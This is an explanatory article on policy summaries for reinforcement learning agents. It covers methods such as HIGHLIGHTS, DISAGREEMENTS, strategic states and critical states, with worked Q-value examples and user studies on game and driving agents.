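# Policy summaries and abstract policy graphs for explaining reinforcement learning agents

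## From explaining one action to summarizing a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in every state. A policy summary, which some papers call a "strategy summary", is a short account of an agent's behavior across situations, usually a few chosen clips of the agent at work. It is meant to help a person understand the policy as a whole, since nobody can watch the agent in every situation. Policy summaries are part of explainable reinforcement learning, a field for which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers. Most experiments on policy summaries use small agents, such as characters in arcade games, simulated cars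 on a short stretch of road, and figures that move between squares in a gridworld.

A driver deciding whether to let her car drive itself needs to know how it will behave on roads where she has never watched it. Amir and Amir (2018), whose paper *HIGHLIGHTS* introduced summarization as a formal problem, point out that a user who can anticipate a self-driving car's behavior will be readier to take control where it might do badly. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) describe a passenger who can't anticipate what the car will do. The car has to change lanes quickly before a right turn, and it brakes suddenly to merge behind another vehicle because it rates speeding up and merging in front as unsafe. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety far above efficiency will expect the braking, but one who doesn't may be frightened.

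She could ask for the car's success rate, but that is an average over whatever situations the testers happened to run, and it leaves out how the agent succeeded. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, trained an agent that crossed a gridworld full of moving obstacles in all 500 test episodes. They then gave a language model written logs of 50 episodes and had it describe the agent's behavior. According to that description, the agent avoided obstacles well when its path was clear but behaved inconsistently among closely spaced ones, sometimes taking a longer route or turning for no reason. The agent still succeeded despite these detours, and the description comes from a language model, so this doesn't prove there is a hidden danger. Still, anyone who meant to put the agent into a more crowded grid would want to know about the detours, which the 100% success rate doesn't show.

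She could also ask why the car braked just now. Many methods answer such questions by identifying the features of the situation that most influenced the decision. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such an answer is not enough for a human supervisor to decide whether to trust the system. It covers one state at a time and leaves out the actions that will follow, so it does not show the agent's overall competence. The driver may learn that a gray car in the next lane triggered the braking, but not what her car would do about a cyclist, or about the same gray car in heavy rain.

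Enough explanations of single actions might together describe the whole policy, but someone would have to choose which of the many possible decisions to explain. Policy summaries aim to solve this problem of choosing.

### Global and local, before and after

*A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Amitai and Amir, 2024) distinguishes local explanations, which concern the agent's decision in one particular state, from global explanations, which describe its overall strategy. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) gives the example of an agent that recommends medical treatments. A local explanation might explain why the agent prescribed a certain drug to a certain patient, while a global summary would show patients in various conditions and the treatment the agent would assign to each.

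Most local explanations are given after the agent has acted (*ex post*), when somebody wants to know why it did what it did. A policy summary is global and usually comes beforehand (*ex ante*), while the user is still deciding how much to leave to the agent. But scope does not determine timing. An investigator could, for example, summarize a car's whole policy after a crash.

The term "post hoc" can be confusing here. In explainable machine learning, it describes an explanation produced after the agent's training, as opposed to a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. A policy summary is therefore normally both post hoc and *ex ante*, because it comes after training and before the drive.

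Surveys differ on how much research explains whole policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) described explanations of long-term behavior as less studied, though critical for judging an agent's overall competence. Saulières's later survey of the same name lists far more work at the policy level, partly because it classifies methods differently. Saulières counts decision trees and other readable policies as explanations of a policy, 88 works in all. Milani and colleagues put decision trees among explanations of single actions, since a tree lets a reader trace why the agent chose one action in one state. Saulières also has a middle category, between single actions and policies, for methods that explain one particular run of the agent.

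### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, a description of the current situation. For a car, this might include its speed and the positions of nearby vehicles. The agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, with a probability that depends on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward $R$, a number that rates what just happened. The policy, written $\pi$, gives the action $\pi(s)$ if it is deterministic, or a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action if it is stochastic. A trajectory is a sequence of consecutive states and the agent's actions in them. In some tasks the agent sees only part of the state, called an observation, and the policy takes this as input instead of the full state.

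The agent aims at the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, does the weighting: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its size. The value of a state is the discounted total that the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s, \text{ follow } \pi \,\right]$$

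Here $r_t$ is the reward received $t$ steps from now, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. The Q-value, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, whether or not the policy would choose $a$, and following the policy from then on. For a deterministic policy, $V_\pi(s) = Q_\pi(s, \pi(s))$.

Suppose a car is approaching its exit on a highway. It earns a reward of 10 on arrival and nothing before that, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If it takes the exit, it arrives on the second step, so the Q-value of exiting is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If it stays on the highway, it has to loop back and arrives on the fifth step, which gives $0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 6.56$. Under a policy that takes the exit, the value of this state is 9. If roadworks close the ramp half of the time, forcing the car onto the long loop, the Q-value of trying to exit falls to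 the average of the two outcomes, about 7.78. With an open ramp and $\gamma = 1$, both actions would have a Q-value of 10, so comparing their Q-values would not identify the exit as an important choice.

Agents do not start out with these numbers. A common algorithm, Q-learning, corrects an estimate a little after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

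Here $r$ is the reward just received and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. If the car's estimate for exiting is 5, its best estimate on the open ramp is already the correct 10, and $\alpha = 0.5$, one more trip down the ramp raises the estimate for exiting to $5 + 0.5 \times (0 + 9 - 5) = 7$, still below the true value of 9. An agent that stopped learning at this point would rate exiting barely above staying on the highway. Any method that uses Q-values to decide what to show people inherits such errors.

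In large problems, a table cannot hold a Q-value for every state and action, so a neural network approximates the values, the policy or both. A computer can query the resulting policy in any state, but the policy is opaque because nobody can read it from the network's weights.

Listing the agent's action in every state would not help either. Amir and colleagues observe that a self-driving car's state combines speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the output of several kinds of sensor, which produces far more combinations than a person can review. Even an experienced driver may never have thought about what to do when a tire explodes on a nearby car. Amir and colleagues also cite earlier research that found that users' mental models of systems are incomplete and unstable, and that users have trouble running those models in their heads to predict behavior.

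### Summarizing as a selection problem

If people can see only a little, somebody has to choose what they see. Amir and Amir put the task as follows. Start from execution traces, the records of an agent acting in its environment. From these, choose a set $T = \langle t_1, \ldots, t_k \rangle$ of trajectories, each made up of $l$ consecutive states with the agent's actions in them:

$$t_j = \langle (s_i, a_i), \ldots, (s_{i+l-1}, a_{i+l-1}) \rangle$$

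The number $k$ is the summary budget, which limits the time and mental effort a viewer needs to understand the summary. The summary is made of trajectories because a single state and its action are seldom informative out of context. For example, one second of a car's driving shows very little.

A summary can show only a small part of an agent's behavior. An hour of driving with one decision per second yields 3,600 state-action pairs. A summary of five 40-step clips, the size Amir and Amir used in their experiments, shows 200 of them, or under 6%. That hour is also only a tiny sample of the situations the car could meet.

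The definition fixes the form of a summary but doesn't specify what makes one summary better than another. It also limits the choice to situations that occur in the traces. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne relax the definition by assuming access to a simulator of the agent and by allowing the size $k$ to vary. When $k$ is not fixed, the problem is to find the smallest summary that guarantees some property, such as coverage of the whole range of states.

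A policy summary shows only selected moments because much of what an agent does is dull. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Someone who watches all the footage may stop early or lose focus, and so miss the important moments.

Uneventful footage can be uninformative as well as boring. Huang and colleagues point out that on an empty highway a car will keep to its lane and drive at the speed limit no matter how it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars. A passenger could ride for hours in these conditions without being able to tell whether the car was aggressive or defensive.

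Amir and Amir also tested how well people judge agents when they just watch from the start. They recruited 40 people online and showed them clips of agents playing a version of Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and runs from ghosts. For each pair of agents, participants chose which one should play on their behalf, and they earned a small bonus for picking the better player. In one condition, the clips were the first five stretches of play, which imitates watching until time runs out. In another, an algorithm selected the clips. The odds of a correct choice were about twelve times as high with the selected clips.

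The opening clips were most misleading when participants compared the weakest agent with the strongest. This should have been the easiest comparison, since the agents averaged 2,262 and 3,826 points. Participants often described the stronger agent's play as risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that it took more chances early in the game. The study used one game and one maze, and the opening of a Pac-Man game probably differs from the rest of it more than the first ten minutes of a commute differ from the next ten. But the result shows that unselected footage can mislead viewers about which agent is better.

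### Representation, extraction and interface

Choosing trajectories is only one part of summarizing a policy. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) and a longer 2019 paper by the same researchers divide summarization into three components: a way to represent states, a way to extract the states worth showing, and an interface. The longer paper's running example is a robot that searches for victims after an earthquake while a human operator monitors it.

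The robot's state may contain raw readings from many sensors, while the operator thinks about a map and which parts of the building might collapse. Representing states means translating the robot's description into the operator's terms, probably with help from experts in the field. The translation also leaves fewer distinct states to choose from. But if it drops a feature the robot reacts to, the operator will see the robot act differently in two situations that look identical, with no explanation.

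Extraction takes the agent's strategy as input and picks the states to show. To guide this choice, the 2018 paper proposes drawing on the agent's own decision model, including its Q-values, and on human judgment. Researchers could gather that judgment by having people program their own agents for the same task and checking which situations those programs treat differently. The 2019 paper adds the idea of choosing examples from which a learner could reconstruct the policy.

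These criteria can conflict. A summary chosen only for high stakes might show the robot repeatedly escaping collapses but never dealing with a fire, poor visibility or victims scattered over several sites. The choice of situations also depends on the user's purpose. An operator who must pick one of two robots needs to see the situations in which they act differently, while one who will work with a single robot needs to know its blind spots. The summary should also state how likely each situation is, or a viewer may take a rare scene for a typical one.

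A suitable interface depends on the domain. Video suits a car or a robot, but plots of market trends with the agent's actions beside them may work better for an agent that gives investment advice. Amir and colleagues want users to be able to steer the summary, for instance by asking for riskier situations or by describing a scenario and asking what the robot would do in it. They also suggest using the interface to study how people generalize, by showing viewers a simple summary and then asking them to predict the agent's action in a new situation. This would test what the extraction method has to assume about how viewers generalize.

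Neither paper tests the proposed framework as a whole. Later research has focused mostly on extraction. Of the 29 works that Saulières classifies as policy summaries, 13 present sequences of behavior and 8 present critical states, roughly the states that most affect the agent's behavior. Researchers disagree about what a person with little time should see.

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, selects states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's future reward. Huang and colleagues prefer informative scenes, from which a viewer can infer what the agent is trying to achieve, such as a car cutting in front of another. Topin and Veloso use a small graph instead of scenes. Each node stands for a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each edge gives the probability of moving from one group to the next. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026)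 use a language model to turn logs of many episodes into a written description of the strategy, because they think selected scenes leave viewers with too much to piece together.

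## Choosing the states where the action matters most

A driver who misses a turn in a city can often take the next one and arrive at about the same time. A driver who misses a highway exit may face a long detour. Amir and Amir use this contrast to explain state importance, which measures how much the choice of action matters in a state. They define it as the gap between the Q-values of the best and the worst available action:

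$$I(s) = \max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

The importance is 2.44 for the car approaching its exit, where exiting has a Q-value of 9 and staying on the highway has a Q-value of 6.56. It is only 0.1 at a city corner where the two choices have Q-values of 9 and 8.9.

The measure is older than policy summaries. Saulières traces it to work by Clouse in 1996, and other researchers have used it to decide when one program should advise another that is still learning. If the advising program can give advice only a few times, it should do so when a mistake would do the most harm. Similar reasoning applies to HIGHLIGHTS, where a viewer can watch only a few clips.

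Amir and Amir mention other possible criteria, such as how often the agent meets a state. They start with importance because viewers need to see what the agent does in states where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### How HIGHLIGHTS works

HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips while the agent acts in a simulator. With the settings that Amir and Amir used in their experiments, it works as follows:

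1. The agent takes a step. The program adds the state and action to a running record of the last 40 steps ($l = 40$) and drops the oldest entry.
2. The program computes the importance of the state from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips ($k = 5$), the state gets in. If the summary is full, the state gets in only if its importance is higher than the lowest score in the summary. It then replaces the clip with that score.
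4. Ten steps later, the program saves the running record as the clip for that state. The clip shows the 29 states that led up to the important one, the important state itself and the 10 that followed.
5. The program waits until 50 steps after the important state before it lets in another one, so that clips don't overlap.
6. The process continues through 50 simulated games.

If the five clips in the summary have scores of 12, 18, 20, 31 and 45, a new state with a score of 25 would replace the clip with a score of 12.

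The program never has to store all the footage, which saves time and memory, and it can run while the agent is training. But it takes the first state that qualifies, even if a better one is about to come. If the program selects the state with a score of 25 and a ghost corners Pac-Man 20 steps later, in a state with a score of 60, the waiting rule excludes the second state, and the first clip ends ten steps too early to show it. Over 50 games a similar scene will probably come up again, unless such scenes are rare.

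Amir and Amir want a summary to include the agent's failures as well as its successes. The highlight videos that sports scouts watch often leave a player's failures out. Amir and Amir's formula can include them because it scores a state by how much the choice of action matters there, not by how well things turn out.

The most important states in a game may all look alike, so HIGHLIGHTS can fill a summary with five nearly identical escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV changes the third step. It compares the new state with the most similar state in the summary, and the new state replaces that state only if its score is higher. If the new state has a score of 25 and most resembles the one with 31, it is left out, and the clip with a score of 12, which might show something quite different, stays in the summary. The method needs a measure of similarity between states, such as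 the Euclidean distance between their feature lists.

However, the most similar state in the summary may not be very similar, so the method could exclude a new kind of scene in favor of a clip that hardly resembles it. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, use a version that avoids this problem. They record 10,000 steps of play, sort the states by importance and go down the list, skipping any state that is too similar to one already in the summary or in the footage around it. To set the cutoff, they measure the similarity of every pair in a random sample of 1,000 states and use 3% of that distribution. Because this version sorts all the states before choosing any, a mediocre state can't keep out a better one that comes shortly after it.

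### The worst action or the second-best

Best-minus-worst can give a high score to a state in which almost any action is fine. Suppose a car has four possible actions in each of two states. In state A, the car is on an open road beside a wall. Three actions work about equally well, and the fourth steers it into the wall. In state B, a pedestrian is ahead, and only braking avoids a collision.

| State | Q-values of the four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
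|---|---|---|---|
| A: open road beside a wall | 10, 9.8, 9.5, −40 | 50 | 0.2 |
| B: pedestrian ahead | 5, −20, −22, −25 | 30 | 25 |

HIGHLIGHTS would rank A above B. Yet a viewer would learn little from watching a car not drive into a wall, and if the wall goes on for miles, many states along it will have the same high score. Comparing the best action with the second-best reverses the order:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \operatorname*{second\text{-}highest}_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

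Subtracting the average of all four Q-values also puts B first, by 20.5 to about 12.7.

When Huber and colleagues moved to a different version of Pac-Man, they began scoring a state's importance by the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, instead of the best and worst. In the 2018 version, the agent had at most four moves in any state. The Atari version has nine actions, and some overlap. For example, "left" and "up-left" are interchangeable in many states, so an agent can do well while ignoring one of them. Huber and colleagues counted how often their three agents chose each action and found that two were clearly biased against certain actions. An agent that has rarely tried an action has had little chance to correct that action's Q-value, which may be arbitrarily low. Best-minus-worst then gives the state a high score even if the choice of action matters little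 there.

Huber and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation of why the old measure did not work well in the Atari game. Amir and Amir had already warned that the measure might not make sense when there are many actions, since an agent may never consider the worst one. A later Pac-Man study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), also uses the second-best action. But Admoni and colleagues still give the old best-minus-worst formula for the HIGHLIGHTS summaries in their user study.

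The newer measure can also miss states where the action matters. Suppose the car in state B could also avoid the pedestrian by swerving into an empty lane, so the Q-values are 5, 5, −22 and −25. The gap between the best and second-best actions is now zero, although half of the actions end in a collision. Overlapping actions can have the same effect. If "left" and "up-left" both take Pac-Man away from a ghost, and the agent has learned the correct value of each, the state gets a score of zero even if every other move is fatal.

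In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) object that a large gap between the best and worst actions matters less when several actions are good, as state A illustrates. They therefore multiply the gap by a second factor. They tried several such factors on two standard control tasks, Acrobot and LunarLander, using good and bad runs from the whole training period. For each measure, they ranked the runs by average score and examined the top five.

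In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the five runs that ranked highest by best-minus-worst all lasted until the 1,000-step time limit and earned an average reward of 117. One of the added factors, which was higher when the policy strongly favored a single action, directly addresses the objection but raised the average reward only to 121. The most successful factor measured how close the agent was to its goal, using the value of the current state relative to that of the final state. With this factor, the top five runs had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. In Acrobot, the measures gave almost the same results.

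These results concern finding an agent's best runs, and no viewers took part in the tests. Showing an agent's weaknesses would require a different measure, because favoring states close to the goal tends to leave out failures.

All of these measures rely on the agent's own Q-values. A car that has not learned that hitting pedestrians is bad might give all four actions in state B a value of about 5. The state's importance would then be near zero by any of the formulas, and the summary would leave out the car's most dangerous mistake. Amir and Amir recognize that agents that perform poorly may not identify the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents. That could work if some of the agents had learned about pedestrians, but agents trained in the same simulator might all have missed them.

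### Choosing the better Pac-Man agent

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents that trained longer played better, and the 400-game agent averaged 2,732 points. A regular pellet is worth 10 points and a power pellet 50. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can briefly eat ghosts for 200 points each. The important states therefore include close encounters with ghosts and chances to eat a power pellet.

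The 40-person experiment compared HIGHLIGHTS with randomly chosen clips as well as the opening clips of play. The videos did not show the score. In a second experiment, 48 people chose between agents in the same way, using HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips.

| Experiment | Summaries compared | Odds ratio for a correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS against opening clips | 12.09 |
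| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2.38 |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 3.06 |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weaker agents only | 4.2 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of being right with one summary to the odds with another. If people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that they chose correctly about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the one over opening clips, which were an unusually weak baseline because they made the strongest agent look reckless. Random clips are a fairer baseline for testing whether importance is a good way to choose clips.

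The difficulty of the comparison also affected the results. The hardest pair was the two weaker agents, whose average scores were only 470 points apart. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only for comparing the middle agent with the strongest. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and strongest differed so much that random clips were enough. When they combined the data from both experiments, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better for all three pairs.

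Participants rated HIGHLIGHTS as significantly more helpful than the other summaries only for the strongest agent. The HIGHLIGHTS video was useful because it showed that this agent could lead ghosts away and eat power pellets so that it could then eat the ghosts. Only some of the random videos showed these skills, and the opening clips didn't. The weaker agents had fewer skills to show, and their less accurate Q-values may also have led to a worse choice of clips.

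HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair of agents. A single revealing clip may account for much of the improvement, because participants often explained their choice by saying that ghosts had caught the weakest agent in one clip, or that the middle agent had eaten ghosts. Apparently everyone saw the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of a given agent, while the random clips could vary from person to person. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to these particular videos than of how often the algorithm produces a good video. Huber and colleagues later provided some further support in a study with 133 people, in which HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also did better than random clips for agents that used neural networks.

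People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they had judged the agents. In the first experiment, participants comparing the middle agent with the strongest did much better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again improved accuracy over random clips but not confidence. Amir and Amir think that viewers may find a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. So if a driver says she feels ready to rely on her car after watching five clips, that is little evidence that she understands it.

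### Showing where two agents disagree

People often have to choose between two agents that are both fairly good, and simply watching them may not help much. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) asked people who had watched robots' first scenes how easy it was to tell the robots apart. Of these participants, 80% agreed that it was easy to distinguish the worst robot from the middle one, but only 35% said this of the middle and best robots.

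HIGHLIGHTS summaries can also make good agents hard to compare. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that two capable agents may consider the same states important and take the same actions in them. Their summaries will then look alike, even if the agents behave differently in many other situations. If the summaries show different scenes, the viewer can't tell what one agent would have done in the scenes chosen for the other.

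Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states where the two agents choose different actions, $\pi_1(s) \neq \pi_2(s)$. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. In every state, the program also checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would choose. When their choices differ, the program lets the Disagreer take over for a few steps and records what happens. It then returns the simulator to the state where they disagreed, and the Leader continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which states come up.

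This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the program has to rank them. An agent's Q-values at the moment of disagreement can be misleading. Two cars may each rate the other's choice as poor when one overtakes on the left and the other on the right, only to end up in the same place a few seconds later. Amitai and Amir therefore compare where the agents are after $h$ steps:

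$$Im = \left| V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h}) \right|$$

Here $s^{L}_{+h}$ is the state the Leader reaches and $s^{D}_{+h}$ is the state the Disagreer reaches. The value $V$ of a state is the sum of both agents' valuations. Since the agents may use different scales, the program rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, then takes the agent's highest Q-value in a state as its valuation of that state.

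Suppose the agents value the Leader's final state at 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 1.7, and the Disagreer's at 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 0.7. The disagreement has an importance of 1.0 because both agents value the Leader's final state more highly. Now suppose a cautious car and a fast car each value their own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.5. Both totals are 1.4, so the importance is zero. The formula gives a low rank to disagreements in which each agent prefers its own result. A car buyer may want to see these disagreements since, as Amitai and Amir note, some people want a very safe car and others would accept more risk to get somewhere faster. Saulières lists only one other work that compares policies, by Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, and that work looks for differences in preference.

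The final summary has five clips, each showing both agents on screen at once. To avoid repetition, the program excludes clips that start or end in the same state as another, or that overlap too much.

Amitai and Amir first tested the method with Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river by jumping on floating logs. The expert agent averaged 110,000 points, one with less training averaged 50,000, and one that was worse at seeing approaching cars averaged 55,000. Some of the 74 participants saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries. The others saw separate videos of each agent made with HIGHLIGHTS, which ranked states by the gap in value between the best and second-best actions.

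The HIGHLIGHTS group struggled to identify the better agent, even though the expert scored about twice as much as the others. Some participants thought the expert was indecisive, probably because one clip showed it jumping back and forth between logs. The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs. As in the Pac-Man experiments, the more accurate group was not significantly more confident.

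However, the experiment can't separate the effects of two advantages that the DISAGREEMENTS group had. The algorithm chose scenes in which the agents differed, and the videos showed the agents side by side.

The second experiment used simulated cars on a highway. None was better than the others, but they differed in driving style. One tended to drive fast in the right lane, another to stay far from other vehicles, and a third to drive fast with a clear lane ahead. Amitai and Amir asked 45 people which car had more of a given trait. When people compared the right-lane car with the distance-keeping car, they did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS video of the distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the right lane. On one question comparing the right-lane and clear-lane cars, they did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly.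 Its clips showed the clear-lane car on an empty stretch, where it could drive faster than the right-lane car and seemed to give less priority to distance. Amitai and Amir conclude only that their method was at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for showing how the cars differed.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, provide better evidence that the choice of scenes matters. In their study, participants corrected an agent that collected colored balls in a gridworld and avoided lava. The program then proposed a new policy that matched the corrections better, and participants had to decide whether to adopt it. The researchers told them that the new policy could be better or worse than the old one.

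One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The other three saw the old and new policies side by side, either on the grid where they had given their corrections, on a random grid or on the grid where the policies' scores differed most. Participants who saw the grid with the largest difference were significantly better at telling whether the update had helped or harmed the agent. Seeing that grid also countered their tendency to assume that their feedback had improved the agent. All three of these groups had the same side-by-side display, so the display alone can't explain the result.

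To find the grid with the largest difference, the program needs a correct way to score the agent. If it has one, it could simply report which policy scores higher on average. The method is more useful when people want to see how the policies differ, or when a rough score is good enough to find revealing scenes but not to choose a policy. One extreme grid could also mislead people about a policy that does better almost everywhere else.

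### Strategic states

A state can matter because the agent is trying to get there, even if a mistake in it would cost little. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, call such intermediate goals strategic states. (Sequeira and Gervasio's "interestingness elements" add still other criteria for choosing scenes.)

Their method first groups states that the agent is likely to move between. In each group $\Phi$, it then looks for states that lie on many of the agent's likely routes out of the group. The count for a state $s$ is:

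$$C(s,\Phi) = \sum_{\substack{s' \in \Phi \\ s' \neq s}} \; \sum_{s'' \notin \Phi} \mathbf{1}\left[\, s \in T(s', s'') \,\right]$$

Here $T(s', s'')$ is the set of states on the most likely path from $s'$ to $s''$ under the agent's policy, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if $s$ is on that path and 0 otherwise. The method picks states with high counts but favors ones that are far apart, so it doesn't choose several neighboring squares.

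In Four Rooms, a gridworld with walls and doors, the groups match the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states are the doors. In the rooms next to the goal's room, the highest-ranked door is the one that leads into it.

State importance, the best Q-value minus the worst, would pick out different squares. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and $\gamma = 0.9$. One step from the goal, the right move has a Q-value of 1. A move in the opposite direction delays arrival by two steps and has a Q-value of 0.81, so the importance is 0.19. In a doorway ten steps from the goal, the same mistake gives an importance of only about 0.07. State importance would therefore favor squares beside the goal, although a viewer would learn more about the agent's route from the doorways. But a summary of strategic states might leave out state B, because a car doesn't aim to meet a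 pedestrian.

Luss and colleagues tested whether their explanations helped people recognize what a small Pac-Man agent was trying to do. One policy ate food and the other hunted the ghost. The researchers removed five of the 37 responses because they were probably duplicates. People identified the policy significantly more often with strategic states than with a visual version of VIPER, which explains a policy with a decision tree. Participants called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% of the VIPER ones.

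The study did not include HIGHLIGHTS, partly because HIGHLIGHTS needs estimates of Q-values. The study therefore doesn't show whether people find strategic states more useful than important ones. The method is also harder to apply to a whole policy when there are many states. In the Pac-Man game, it covered only positions within eight moves of a starting point that someone had to choose.

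## Critical states and deciding when to take control

A driver who has watched clips of her car's most important decisions still has to decide when to take the wheel. She may crash if she does it too rarely, but if she does it constantly, she loses the benefit of a self-driving car. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed showing people a policy's critical states, in which the agent strongly prefers one or a few actions because the others lead to much worse results. They hoped that seeing these states would help people decide whether to use an agent and, if so, when to take control from it.

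### Two definitions

The first definition uses entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. With four actions, entropy is 2 bits if all are equally likely and zero if the policy always takes the same one. A state is critical if its entropy is below a threshold $t$:

$$C_\pi = \{\, s \mid \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) < t \,\}$$

The second definition uses Q-values. It compares the best action with the average of all actions, which is what the agent could expect if it acted at random for one step:

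$$C_\pi = \Big\{\, s \;\Big|\; \max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q_\pi(s,a) > t \,\Big\}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions. The gap is about 12.7 in state A (the open road beside a wall) and 20.5 in state B (the pedestrian ahead), so a threshold of 15 would make only B critical. If the car in state B could also swerve safely, the gap would be 14.25, whereas subtracting the second-best action's value from the best's would give zero. But 14.25 is just below the threshold, and the definition doesn't specify how to set it.

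The entropy definition makes sense only for agents trained in a certain way. An agent that maximizes reward alone will usually settle on the action worth 10 in state A, even though two others are nearly as good. Its entropy is then zero in A, in B and everywhere else, so every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for acting randomly:

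$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

$\alpha$ sets the weight of randomness relative to reward. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the car in state A would choose the three harmless actions about 41%, 34% and 25% of the time, which gives an entropy of about 1.56 bits. In state B it would almost always brake, so the entropy would be close to zero.

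Huang and colleagues found the Q-value definition more reliable in practice, because an agent can earn the bonus without varying its behavior. For example, if a simulator treats any steering command beyond a certain limit as a full turn, the agent can vary its commands beyond that limit while the car keeps making the same full turn.

Later papers define critical states differently. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several candidate actions from a trained robot controller and treats a state as critical when the candidates differ widely, as they do just before the robot grasps an object. This is nearly the reverse of the entropy definition. It may suit controllers trained without a bonus for harmless randomness, since disagreement among their actions is more likely to mean uncertainty. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) calls a state critical if the actions the policy might take lead to different distributions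 of total reward, so a policy that always takes the same action in a given state has no critical states.

### The argument for taking over

Huang and colleagues describe a car whose critical states include red lights, pedestrians on a crosswalk and empty crosswalks. The car stops in all three. One person sees it stop at the empty crosswalk and decides not to ride in it. Another is willing to ride but notices that none of the critical states shows someone crossing the road where there is no crosswalk, and plans to take control if that happens.

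The empty crosswalk is a false positive, a state critical for the agent but not for the person. The pedestrian away from a crosswalk is a false negative, critical for the person but not for the agent. The agent can also recognize a critical state but take the wrong action.

If the second person does ride in the car, every state she meets falls into one of three cases:

1. She doesn't consider the state critical. She therefore doesn't mind which action the car takes, and leaves it alone.
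2. The state is critical both for her and for the car. She has already seen and approved what the car does in such states, so she leaves it alone.
3. The state is critical for her but not for the car. She takes over at once.

Without having seen the car's critical states, she could not tell the second case from the third.

The argument assumes, among other things, that the person supervising the agent is an expert. Otherwise, she will misjudge which states are critical. Huang and colleagues accept that this assumption may not hold for tasks more complex than driving or supervising factory robots. Even for simple robots, experience affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. When they took control, experts steered the robot away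 from places where it might fail, but novices and intermediate operators often sent it on unnecessary detours.

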